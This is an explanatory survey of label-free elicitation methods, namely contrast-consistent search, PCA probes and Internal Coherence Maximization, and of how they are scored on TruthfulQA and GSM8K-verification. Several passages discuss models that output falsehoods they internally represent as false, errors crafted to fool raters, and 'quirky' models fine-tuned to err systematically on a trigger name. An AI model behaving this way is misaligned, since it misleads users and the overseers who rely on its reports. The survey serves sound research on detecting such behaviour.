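# How well unsupervised elicitation methods score on truthfulness and misconception benchmarks

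## How label-free methods are tested for truthfulness

Unsupervised elicitation, also called label-free elicitation, is the attempt to get a language model's judgements on a task without giving it any correct labels. A language model learns a good deal about which statements are true and which sums are correct by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, but this training doesn't require it to judge a given claim. Researchers normally get such judgements by showing the model examples with the correct answers attached, or by training it further on them. Some label-free methods instead extract a judgement from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. Others have the model label a set of examples itself and keep the labels that fit together best. Since 2022, researchers have scored such methods on claims that pit truth against common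 misconceptions, and on correct and incorrect worked solutions.

### Why anyone wants judgements without labels

Label-free methods are meant to avoid problems with human supervision. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat the misconceptions in it. If developers instead reward text that human raters like, the model may learn to output errors that the raters cannot spot. Both problems come from the training objective rather than the model's ability, so Burns and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will fix them. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth and recognising it by its logical consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true and few other features of a text follow that rule.

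In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) emphasize tasks that models can do better than the people who would label the data. One of their tests is to pick which of two blog posts a man wrote. Their human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a model trained on correct labels reached about 80%, so training on the annotators' labels would have limited the model's accuracy. Wen and colleagues think that pretrained models already have concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness, and that training only needs to draw them out.

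Label-free methods are meant for questions that nobody can grade, where no answer key would reveal a failure. Researchers can score them only on questions with known answers, so they usually take a benchmark, withhold its answers (the gold labels) while the method runs, and then use them to score it on held-out items. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) specifies that during training a method may not use information about the mix of true and false items, any distracting features in the data, or whether each item has an objective answer. The paper also argues that ordinary benchmarks make the task too easy, because truth is usually their most prominent feature, true and false items are balanced, and every item has a definite answer.

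### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have high probability on the text a model learned from. For example, when they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, which many people also believe. Multiplication errors don't count as imitative falsehoods, because a model that learned its training text better would make fewer of them.

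Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves, in two batches. For the first, they wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them several times on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Drawing on that experience, they wrote another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, without testing them on GPT-3 first. The questions are short, with a median length of nine words, and cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues chose them because the popular answer is false, so they are not a random sample of facts.

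Each question comes with a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones and a source, often a Wikipedia page. There are about 6,900 reference answers, a little over eight per question. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so the astrological claim that Libras have friendly personalities counts as false. Two outside researchers checked the reference answers. One chose between a true and a false answer on 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. Lin and colleagues suspect that haste explains some of this. Even so, the last few points of a 97% or 98% score might reflect agreement with them on doubtful cases.

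The original version of TruthfulQA asks a model to write a full-sentence answer, which a person then judges. "No comment" counts as truthful. A multiple-choice version measures how much probability the model puts on the true reference answers compared with the false ones. Lin and colleagues meant both versions for zero-shot use, with no examples from TruthfulQA in the prompt, and they suspected that scores with examples would overstate how truthful a model is in practice.

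Wen and colleagues turned the benchmark into a classification task. Their prompt gives a question, an answer presented as a "Claim", and the unfinished sentence "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with True or False. In one item, the question is which cities get less rainfall than Boston, and the claim is that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. The model now judges existing answers instead of writing its own, and it can no longer decline to answer. Wen and colleagues also use claims from the benchmark as training material, with the labels removed, which the original rules did not allow for. The new version has 3,560 claims but only 817 questions, so the claims must average more than four per question and are far from independent. It is disputed whether a high score shows that a model knows what is true.

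### GSM8K-verification

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school maths word problems with worked solutions, published by Karl Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. It is ordinarily used to test whether a model can solve the problems, but in the verification task the model judges a solution it is given. Wen and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem from language models and put each one into the same True-or-False format. In one of their examples, a boy called Arnel has ten boxes of pencils. The claim shows the calculations for how many pencils he gave away, how many he started with and how many were in each box, and ends with the answer 5.

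A solution can reach the right number through wrong working, so Wen and colleagues based the gold labels on the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, to check the steps against those that GSM8K provides. The gold labels therefore depend partly on another model's judgment. If Claude mislabeled a solution, a label-free method that judged it correctly would be marked wrong.

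The task also depends on whether the model may reason before it answers. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments, every method has to produce its verdict without a written chain of reasoning. A model that could easily solve a problem by writing out the steps may still miss an error in someone else's solution when it has to answer immediately.

| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Item to judge | One answer to a question that invites a misconception | One sampled solution to a school maths problem |
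| Basis of the gold label | Reference answers by Lin and colleagues | Final answer, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet's check of the steps |
| Training items (Wen and colleagues) | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Test items (Wen and colleagues) | 1,000 | 2,971 |
| Main base model (Wen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |

As the last row shows, Wen and colleagues used two Llama 3.1 base models, which Meta had pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. They ran TruthfulQA on the model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K on the one with 8 billion, so a gap between a method's two scores may come from the task or from the model.

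### What a constant answer would earn

A method that answers False to every item scores 60% on a set where 60% of the claims are false, even though it cannot tell true claims from false ones. Interpreting an accuracy figure therefore requires knowing the share of true items, which Wen and colleagues do not give for either dataset.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the datasets of Wen and colleagues in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and describe the training sets as approximately balanced. Their GSM8K test set has one right and one wrong solution for each problem, so exactly 50% of the solutions are correct. Canavan and colleagues filtered their GSM8K data to the same pattern. The test set of Wen and colleagues has an odd number of solutions (2,971), so it cannot follow that pattern exactly, but it may well be close to balanced.

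The TruthfulQA baseline is less clear. Wen and colleagues describe the plain base model's accuracy of about 60% as close to random guessing. But on 1,000 balanced and independent items, random guessing would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so 60% would be more than six standard errors above chance. Either the base model picked up something real, one class made up well over half of the test set, or the grouping of claims by question made the noise much larger than the simple formula allows. The published figures are not enough to tell which. A TruthfulQA score in the fifties or low sixties is therefore weak evidence of anything, while a score near 90% is well above chance on any reasonably balanced test set.

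### Baselines and ceilings

A method's score is hard to interpret without a lower and an upper baseline. The usual lower baseline is zero-shot prompting, in which the model is given the item and the unfinished sentence, with no examples, and the verdict is whichever of True and False it gives the higher probability. A base model may favour one of the two words regardless of the claim. Burns and colleagues correct for this by moving the threshold until half of the verdicts fall on each side, which raised accuracy by about 5% on average in their experiments. The correction makes sense because they had balanced the labels themselves, but someone with only unlabelled claims would not know where to put the threshold. Wen and colleagues instead use a prompt that Anthropic had optimised to make a base model behave like an assistant.

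Random labels provide a stricter baseline. The prompt contains a few example claims, each marked True or False at random; Shrivastava and colleagues mark half True and half False. These labels don't indicate which claims are true, but the examples still show the model the task format and the words to answer with. If a label-free method scores no higher than this baseline, its labels have not helped.

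Researchers set the ceiling by giving the model the gold labels. They either fill the prompt with as many correctly labelled examples as fit (many-shot prompting) or fine-tune the model on them, which adjusts its parameters. Wen and colleagues also compare against current practice, using labels from ordinary human annotators, where these exist, and the commercial chat versions of the models.

Methods that read a model's activations have their own floor and ceiling. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as input and returns a score. Researchers get the floor from a probe with a random direction and the ceiling from a probe trained on gold labels, for which Burns and colleagues use logistic regression. This ceiling differs from gold-label fine-tuning because the supervised probe leaves the model unchanged and can use only distinctions that are linearly separable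 in the activations. A label-free probe that matches its supervised counterpart may still score far below a fine-tuned model.

### Gap recovered

To put results from several datasets on one scale, Shrivastava and colleagues report how much of the distance between floor and ceiling a method covers. As a formula:

gap recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (gold − zero-shot)

Suppose zero-shot prompting scores 60%, training on gold labels scores 90%, and a label-free method scores 84%. The method has gained 24 of the 30 points between zero-shot prompting and gold labels, so it has recovered 80% of the gap. A recovery of 0% means the method does no better than zero-shot prompting, and 100% means it does as well as training on gold labels. Values below 0% or above 100% are possible.

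A poor zero-shot prompt makes every method look better on this measure. If the floor in the example drops to 50%, the same 84% recovers 34 points out of 40, or 85%. A narrow gap makes the measure sensitive to small changes in accuracy. With a floor of 70% and a ceiling of 73%, a method at 72% recovers two thirds of the gap, and one more correct answer in a hundred would raise that to 100%. The ceiling also depends on how many gold labels were used to set it. Shrivastava and colleagues use different end points for prompting and fine-tuning. They compare prompting methods with many-shot prompting on gold labels, and fine-tuned models with models fine-tuned on gold labels, so percentages from the two comparisons are not directly comparable.

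### AUROC

Computing accuracy requires a threshold for how high a claim must score to be judged true. AUROC needs no such threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false claims score 0.5 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

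Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and so does giving every claim the same score if ties count as half. This holds whatever the share of true items in the test set, which is one reason AUROC suits data where one class is rare. Canavan and colleagues use it to test whether methods can still rank correct solutions above incorrect ones after training on an imbalanced set. An AUROC of 0.83 does not mean 83% accuracy, because a method can rank claims very well and still label nearly all of them true if its threshold is too low.

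### Where labels come back in for probes

A label-free probe can sort answers into two classes without identifying which class is the true one. Prompting avoids this problem because the model answers with the word "True" or "False". The kind of probe that Burns and colleagues introduced uses contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". The probe compares the activations for the two versions along some direction and classifies the item by the sign of the difference. Training pushes the two versions towards opposite scores, but it does not determine which sign means true. Reversing the direction flips every classification, so the same probe can have 80% or 20% accuracy depending on which class is treated as true.

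Burns and colleagues resolve this by scoring both readings against the test labels and reporting the better score. They describe a way to choose between them without labels, using conjunctions of statements, but do not use it for their main results. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, and Wen and colleagues also report the better score. Canavan and colleagues do the equivalent with AUROC.

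Taking the better of the two readings raises a random guesser's average score only slightly. On n balanced items, the share of correct guesses varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50%/√n. Taking the better reading turns any score below 50% into one equally far above it, so the average reported score is 50% plus the average distance from 50%. For a normal distribution, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives an average score of about 50% + 40%/√n. This is 51.3% on 1,000 items and 52% on 400, the size of the test split for most datasets in the work of Burns and colleagues.

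Choosing the more accurate of the two ways to read a probe's output raises the score of a random probe much more than that of random guesses. A random direction through real activations often lines up slightly with or against truth across the whole dataset, so its mistakes are not independent from item to item. Fry and colleagues tried random directions on five datasets and four sets of activations and found an average accuracy of 63.9%, against 86.7% for supervised probes. Every direction has an opposite with the complementary score, so if both are equally likely to be drawn, the average would be 50% without the choice of reading, and that choice adds the other 13.9 points. The right baseline for a label-free probe is therefore the score of a random probe on the same activations, which can be far above 50%.

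Researchers can also use labels to choose which layer of the network a probe reads. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and a probe may work well on one but badly on another. Burns and colleagues use the last layer by default, which needs no labels. Canavan and colleagues choose the layer where contrast-consistent search, the label-free probe of Burns and colleagues, does best on the unmodified GSM8K data, and use that layer for all their probes. Wen and colleagues report the highest accuracy that contrast-consistent search reaches on any layer, using the better of its two readings. If each of 32 layers gave independent random guesses, the best accuracy chosen this way would average nearly 54% on 1,000 items. Real layers are not independent, so this figure is only a guide to how much the selection can raise scores.

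Labels can also enter through the settings of the training procedure. Fry and colleagues chose the main setting of their new probe with a search that used labels, and they say the method still requires labels for that reason. Wen and colleagues adjusted a comparable setting of their algorithm by watching how fast the search ran, without using validation data. But when they compared that algorithm with the probe, they used labels to pick the probe's best layer and best reading. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the algorithm also used the gold labels on TruthfulQA to determine which answers to a question had to share a verdict, which can artificially raise accuracy.

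## The case that a model's activations reveal truth without labels

The case for reading truth from activations rests mainly on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free probe that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. They turned a logical property of truth into a training objective and reported that the resulting probes answered questions more accurately, on average, than the model's own outputs did.

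### The argument from negation

A model's activations for a text are a list of numbers, often a few thousand. A direction weights those numbers to give a single score. Some directions track recognisable features of the text, such as whether a review is favourable. Burns and colleagues expect truth to be one of these features because it is useful for many of the tasks a model learns. If so, a model could represent a statement as false and still output it, for instance because people often write it.

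Without labels, it is hard to tell which direction in a model's activations represents truth. Burns and colleagues use negation to find it. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false, so their probabilities of being true should add up to one. The topic stays the same, since both versions are about cats. Burns and colleagues think few other features reverse between the two versions as truth does, so a direction along which the versions reliably get opposite values probably represents truth.

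The argument requires that the model can judge the statement, that it does so while reading it, and that the result is readable along a single direction. Nobody can check these conditions from the outside, and Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when the model meets them. They also conjecture that few other features obey negation, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure CCS looks for.

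### How CCS works

CCS trains on contrast pairs, which are two texts that differ only in their final answer. The text x⁺ ends in "Yes" and x⁻ ends in "No", though any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the final word, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

These two sets of activations differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same for the "No" texts with their own average, μ⁻:

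φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose that along one direction every "Yes" text has the value 3 and every "No" text has the value −3, whatever the question. A probe along this direction would give the two halves of each pair probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, which are confident and opposite, as CCS requires, but contain no information about truth. Subtracting each group's average turns all of these values into 0, so the probe can't use the direction. Information about truth remains after the subtraction as long as "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. So does information about any other feature that differs within pairs and varies from question to question.

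The probe then converts the adjusted activations into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is the direction, with one weight per activation, and b is a constant. Training looks for values of θ and b that make the sum of two losses small, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a probe can minimize this loss alone by outputting 0.5 for every text. The confidence loss rules this out because it is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. However, a probe can minimize the confidence loss alone by outputting 0 for every text, which means rejecting both "Yes" and "No". The table gives the losses for three invented pairs.

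| Pair | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one version likely, the other unlikely | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B: undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: both versions unlikely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The average loss over the three pairs is about 0.32, and training would adjust the probe to lower it. Swapping the two probabilities in pair A leaves its loss at 0.05, so training cannot determine which class is the true one. Burns and colleagues train probes from ten random starting points and keep the one with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

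To answer a question, they average the two estimates that "Yes" is correct:

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

For pair A this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes" if high values mean true. Burns and colleagues describe how to determine which class means true without labels, if the model can also judge compound statements. When the probe puts two statements in different classes, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is also false. The probe's class for that joined statement is therefore the class of false statements.

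Fry and colleagues point out that this averaging makes CCS less like a truth detector than it appears. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which reduces to θᵀ(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0. The constant b drops out, so only the difference within the pair counts. A probe can therefore answer well without separating true statements from false ones in general, as long as it ranks the two versions of each question correctly. Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On yes-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, they trained probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering. The probe with the more confident outputs was right 52.3% of the time, and the one with outputs close to 0.5 was right 97.8%.

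### Two searches that use only the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried two label-free methods that drop the CCS losses and work directly on the differences cᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻). If the two halves of a pair differ in little besides their truth, truth should account for much of the variation in these differences.

The PCA probe finds the direction along which the differences vary most (the first principal component) and classifies each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. One drawback is that variance depends on scale. A network could store a feature in large or small numbers and behave identically if its later layers compensated, so a high-variance feature isn't necessarily important to the model.

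Their bimodal search avoids this by looking for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero. It minimises the ratio

[var(θᵀc below 0) + var(θᵀc at or above 0)] / var(θᵀc)

Differences of −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 give a ratio of about 0.02, because nearly all the variation lies between the groups. Evenly spread values of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.4. Multiplying all the values by ten does not change either ratio.

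PCA has no explicit rule about negation, but in *VINC-S* (2024) a team led from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed that one is implicit in it. For any two quantities A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Let A and B be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. The variance of A − B is large when both scores vary widely and when one tends to be high where the other is low (negative covariance). The wide variation roughly corresponds to the confidence loss in CCS, and the negative covariance to the consistency loss.

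### What the probes scored

Burns and colleagues tested these methods on six language models and ten datasets, with about nine differently worded prompts per dataset. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them without labels and tested on the rest. Their averages exclude T0, because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets, so the table shows means for the other five models. In the table, the gap is measured from calibrated zero-shot prompting to a supervised probe.

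| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 | 0% |
| PCA probe | 70.1% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Bimodal search | 70.2% | 3.7 | 18% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 | 24% |
| Supervised logistic regression | 83.7% | 2.4 | 100% |

CCS beat calibrated prompting by an average of 4 points and depended much less on the wording of the prompt, though it did not beat prompting on every model. An early critic objected in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* that the headline gain was too small. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than 0.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it closes only 24% of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised probe. Zero-shot accuracy without calibration was 62.8%, and CCS would close 40% of the gap if it were measured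 from there.

The calibration relies on an even balance of answers in the data, and that balance also helped CCS. Suppose true texts have the value 1 along some direction and false texts have the value −1. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the differences within pairs have a variance of 4 along that direction. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of them, subtracting the averages removes much of the signal and the variance falls to 1.44, which makes truth easier to miss. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that imbalance harmed CCS and related methods in experiments, and notes that every training set in the original study was balanced.

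None of the ten datasets was a misconception benchmark. Two asked whether a review was positive or negative, two asked for the topic of a text, and two tested whether one passage supported or answered another. The rest asked for the likelier cause or ending of a short story, posed yes-no questions about a passage, or tested everyday physical reasoning. On these tasks the correct answer is usually also the one most people would give, so a probe for what people believe would score about as well as a probe for what is true. The results therefore can't show that CCS finds the truth when most people believe something false. Only later work reported scores on questions of that kind.

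The datasets can be used to test whether CCS merely learns a quirk of each task. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, even where the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "positive" and "negative". The transferred probes usually did about as well as probes trained on the test task itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on transfer, slightly above the 71.2% for training and testing on the same dataset. The direction therefore reflects something the tasks share. This might be truth, or something like how well an answer fits its question, which would coincide with truth on all ten datasets.

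### Activations and outputs

The argument depends more on whether a probe still works when the model's outputs are wrong than on whether it is a few points more accurate. Burns and colleagues tested this by placing seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt, including that a telescope works by eye beams that reflect back into the eye and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that a model would imitate these answers and get the next question wrong, even if it represented the right answer internally.

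With the prefix, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result most directly supports the idea that activations contain knowledge the outputs do not express. But the prefix had little effect on the other models. Across the five models, zero-shot accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 65.4%, and CCS stayed at 71.2%.

It is also unclear how the prefix affected UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the input was unusual rather than because it imitated falsehoods. As evidence for imitation, they show that the prefix made irrelevant words more likely on film reviews, including numbers like those in some of the absurd answers. This is consistent with the model imitating the form of the answers, but it does not show that the model deliberately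 or systematically preferred false ones.

The result also depended on which part of the network the probe read. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS accuracy was stable with the encoder's activations, but when Burns and colleagues used the decoder's, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's outputs fell. If the prefix mainly disturbs how the model produces an answer, a probe that reads an earlier stage would avoid the disturbance without detecting any conflict between what the model represents and what it outputs.

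A test with DeBERTa gives clearer evidence that activations can contain more information than the outputs. DeBERTa learned to fill in masked words, so its outputs are not very informative when nothing is masked. Burns and colleagues gave it complete sentences about Amazon reviews, with "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text. CCS on the activations reached 93.7% accuracy, while a method adapted to read the answer from the outputs reached 71.6%. However, the task was to classify sentiment, and the model had no reason to give a false answer. Burns and colleagues did not test models that actively deceive, because they knew of no suitable setup at the time.

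### Whether the pairs or the losses do the work

The PCA probe reached 98% of the accuracy of CCS without using the CCS losses. This suggests that the contrast pairs, with their averages subtracted separately, account for most of the accuracy. Once a researcher has arranged the data so that truth is the main difference within each pair, a standard statistical technique can find it. CCS then uses negation mainly in constructing the data, and its training objective adds about one point of accuracy.

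Fry and colleagues tested this by comparing several objectives on the same activations. One of their own, the midpoint-displacement loss, makes the trade-off explicit:

L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

Here σ_d² measures how far apart the two halves of a pair lie along a direction of fixed length, and σ_m² measures how far their sum lies from zero. The loss is low when the halves are far apart and balanced around zero, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two requirements. At λ = 0 only the separation counts, and since the activations are centred, the method becomes the PCA probe.

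With λ chosen to resemble CCS, the new loss found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to those of CCS, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Repeated runs of CCS had an average similarity of 0.78 to one another, so this simple trade-off captures much of what CCS does. The new loss had an average accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. With λ chosen for accuracy, which required labels, it reached 75.6%. Random directions scored 63.9% on the same activations. CCS closed 31% of the gap between that baseline and the supervised probes, and PCA closed 41%. Fry and colleagues conclude that the exact form of the loss is not essential and that CCS succeeds because of the paired data.

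The loss does sometimes make a large difference. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) compared the methods on nine datasets with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. PCA usually came close to CCS when the activations were read at the answer word. At the full stop after it, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scored 92% or more. On each of the three, a lower-ranked principal component classified at least 92% of the examples correctly, so the differences still contained the information about truth, but not in their direction of greatest variation.

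Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two CCS losses, on five datasets where the full method worked well. The full method averaged 95.6%, confidence alone 93.8% and consistency alone 65.4%. Under the argument from negation, consistency alone should have done better than confidence alone, since consistency was the property meant to identify truth. The confidence loss did not collapse into its trivial solution, because their probe had no constant b. Without that constant, a probe on centred activations cannot give every text a low score.

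The confidence loss does more than keep the probe away from the useless answer of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem blocked that answer in other ways, and consistency alone still did badly. They attribute this to the many directions along which activations hardly vary. Along these directions, every text gets a probability close to 0.5, so the probabilities for the two halves of each pair automatically add up to about one. The confidence loss steers the search towards directions with more variation, where consistency is more informative. They argue that the right target is relative consistency, in which the sum of the two halves varies little compared with the halves themselves.

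They turned this target into an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem that has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. The solution's accuracy was almost identical to CCS's on datasets where CCS was reliable, and mostly between the best and worst CCS runs on the others. The solution also ranks every direction by how consistent it is. On COPA, a dataset about the more likely cause or effect of an event, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted truth with 70% accuracy. Consistency across pairs was therefore not enough to identify truth, even on one of the original ten datasets.

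EleutherAI tested the value of negation consistency under harder conditions, using models from the Quirky Models benchmark. These models are fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. On one set of prompts, the PCA probe had an average AUROC of 0.611 across all layers. The best settings, which kept the preference for high variance but dropped negation consistency, scored 0.648. The differences are small, and the paired texts were unlike those used to fine-tune the models, so this is weak evidence against negation consistency. The team calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

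### Random probes and rival directions

Even if the pairs explain most of the accuracy, CCS might still have found the direction in which a model represents truth. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that a single such direction exists. Its experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. They were limited to datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. On some of the easier datasets, untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy, so the right baseline for CCS there is 75% rather than 50%.

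In a reply to the post, Collin Burns agreed that future work should use this baseline but disputed that CCS beat it only modestly, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are reasonable, since Roger had selected the cases in which truth was easiest to read, and CCS was clearly better than random directions even in those cases.

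Roger then trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, with each direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first step and only slightly over the whole series. He concluded that many directions look like truth and that it might be hard to determine which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. Burns replied that the probes might all sort statements roughly the same way. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many boundaries will fit between them.

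The probes' accuracy on new questions was also much better than their consistency. A probe that outputs the same probability p for every text has a CCS loss of p² + (2p − 1)², which has a minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. Roger found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss higher than 0.2 on held-out data. They often classified both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, but still answered correctly because they ranked the right version higher. Burns responded that accuracy matters more than the loss, and that a researcher could include the questions of interest in the unlabelled training data. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way to sort answers, but a weaker defence of the argument from negation, which infers that a direction represents truth because it obeys negation.

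Roger's accuracy figures partly support Burns on the rival directions. Two probes that score 92% and 91% on the same questions can disagree on at most 17% of them, since at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. But this limit holds only for questions like those in the test. On questions that people cannot grade, two perpendicular probes could give quite different answers, and neither their benchmark accuracy nor their CCS loss would show which one to trust.

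## The case that coherent self-labelling matches training on correct labels

CCS searches a model's activations for a direction that obeys a rule about negation, but features other than truth can obey the same rule. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the model's own labels instead of its activations. A base model marks a set of unlabelled claims True or False, and ICM searches for the set of labels that best predict one another. The model is then trained on those labels. Wen and colleagues report that this works as well as training on the gold labels on TruthfulQA and GSM8K-verification.

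### Why predictability might succeed where negation failed

A consistency rule excludes some labellings but usually leaves a great many. For example, two questions might have two rival answers each: cracking your knuckles a lot either does nothing in particular or gives you arthritis, and veins look blue either because of the way light scatters or because the blood in them is blue. There are 16 ways to mark these four claims True or False. If two rival answers cannot both be true, nine remain, because each question can have its first answer true, its second true, or neither. The correct labelling and the one that follows popular belief are both among the nine, and the rule does not favour either. With 100 such questions, 3¹⁰⁰ labellings would satisfy the rule.

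Wen and colleagues blame this problem for the weak results of CCS, and they add a second requirement, mutual predictability, which measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt shows all the other claims with their labels. If the prompt marks the arthritis claim False and the light-scattering claim True, a model that recognises the pattern will predict False for the claim about blue blood. Random labels have no pattern, so the model would predict them badly. High mutual predictability therefore means that the labels follow some concept the model can pick up from examples. Wen and colleagues think it also enforces many probabilistic connections between claims that nobody could write down as explicit rules.

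The concept could still be something other than truth, such as popular belief. Someone who believes one health myth may well believe another, so a model could also learn to predict popular beliefs from one another. ICM will favour true labels only if the model can predict them from one another more easily than it can predict labels that match popular beliefs.

### How ICM scores a labelling

ICM gives every set D of labelled claims a score with two parts. The first is mutual predictability:

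P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims and their labels)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. Each term is zero or negative, so the total is zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to every label given the other claims and their labels.

The second part counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

The function c is 1 if the labels on claims i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The sum covers each pair in both orders, so every contradiction counts twice. On GSM8K, two solutions with different final answers contradict each other if both are labelled True. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the same rule for TruthfulQA, namely that two different answers to one question cannot both be correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, the rule ICM actually used on TruthfulQA depended on the gold labels.

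The overall score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability against consistency. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 30 or 20.

The table scores three ways of labelling the four claims about knuckles and veins, with invented probabilities, natural logarithms and α = 50.

| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the other three | α·P | I | U |
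|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Popular answers True | 0.8 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| All four True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The correct labelling scores higher than popular belief because the correct labels are easier for the model to predict, but marking everything True scores higher than both. A run of identical labels is very easy to predict, and the penalty of 4 for two contradictions is too small to offset this. Lowering α to 20 would not change the winner, since the correct labelling would then score −8.4 and "all True" −8.1. Maximizing the score is therefore not enough to find the correct labelling, so ICM also has to remove contradictions directly.

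Consistency rules don't help if popular belief is more predictable than the truth. If the first two probabilities in the table were swapped, labels that follow popular belief would score −21.1 and true labels would score −44.6. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so even a perfect search that allowed no contradictions would return the misconceptions.

### How ICM searches

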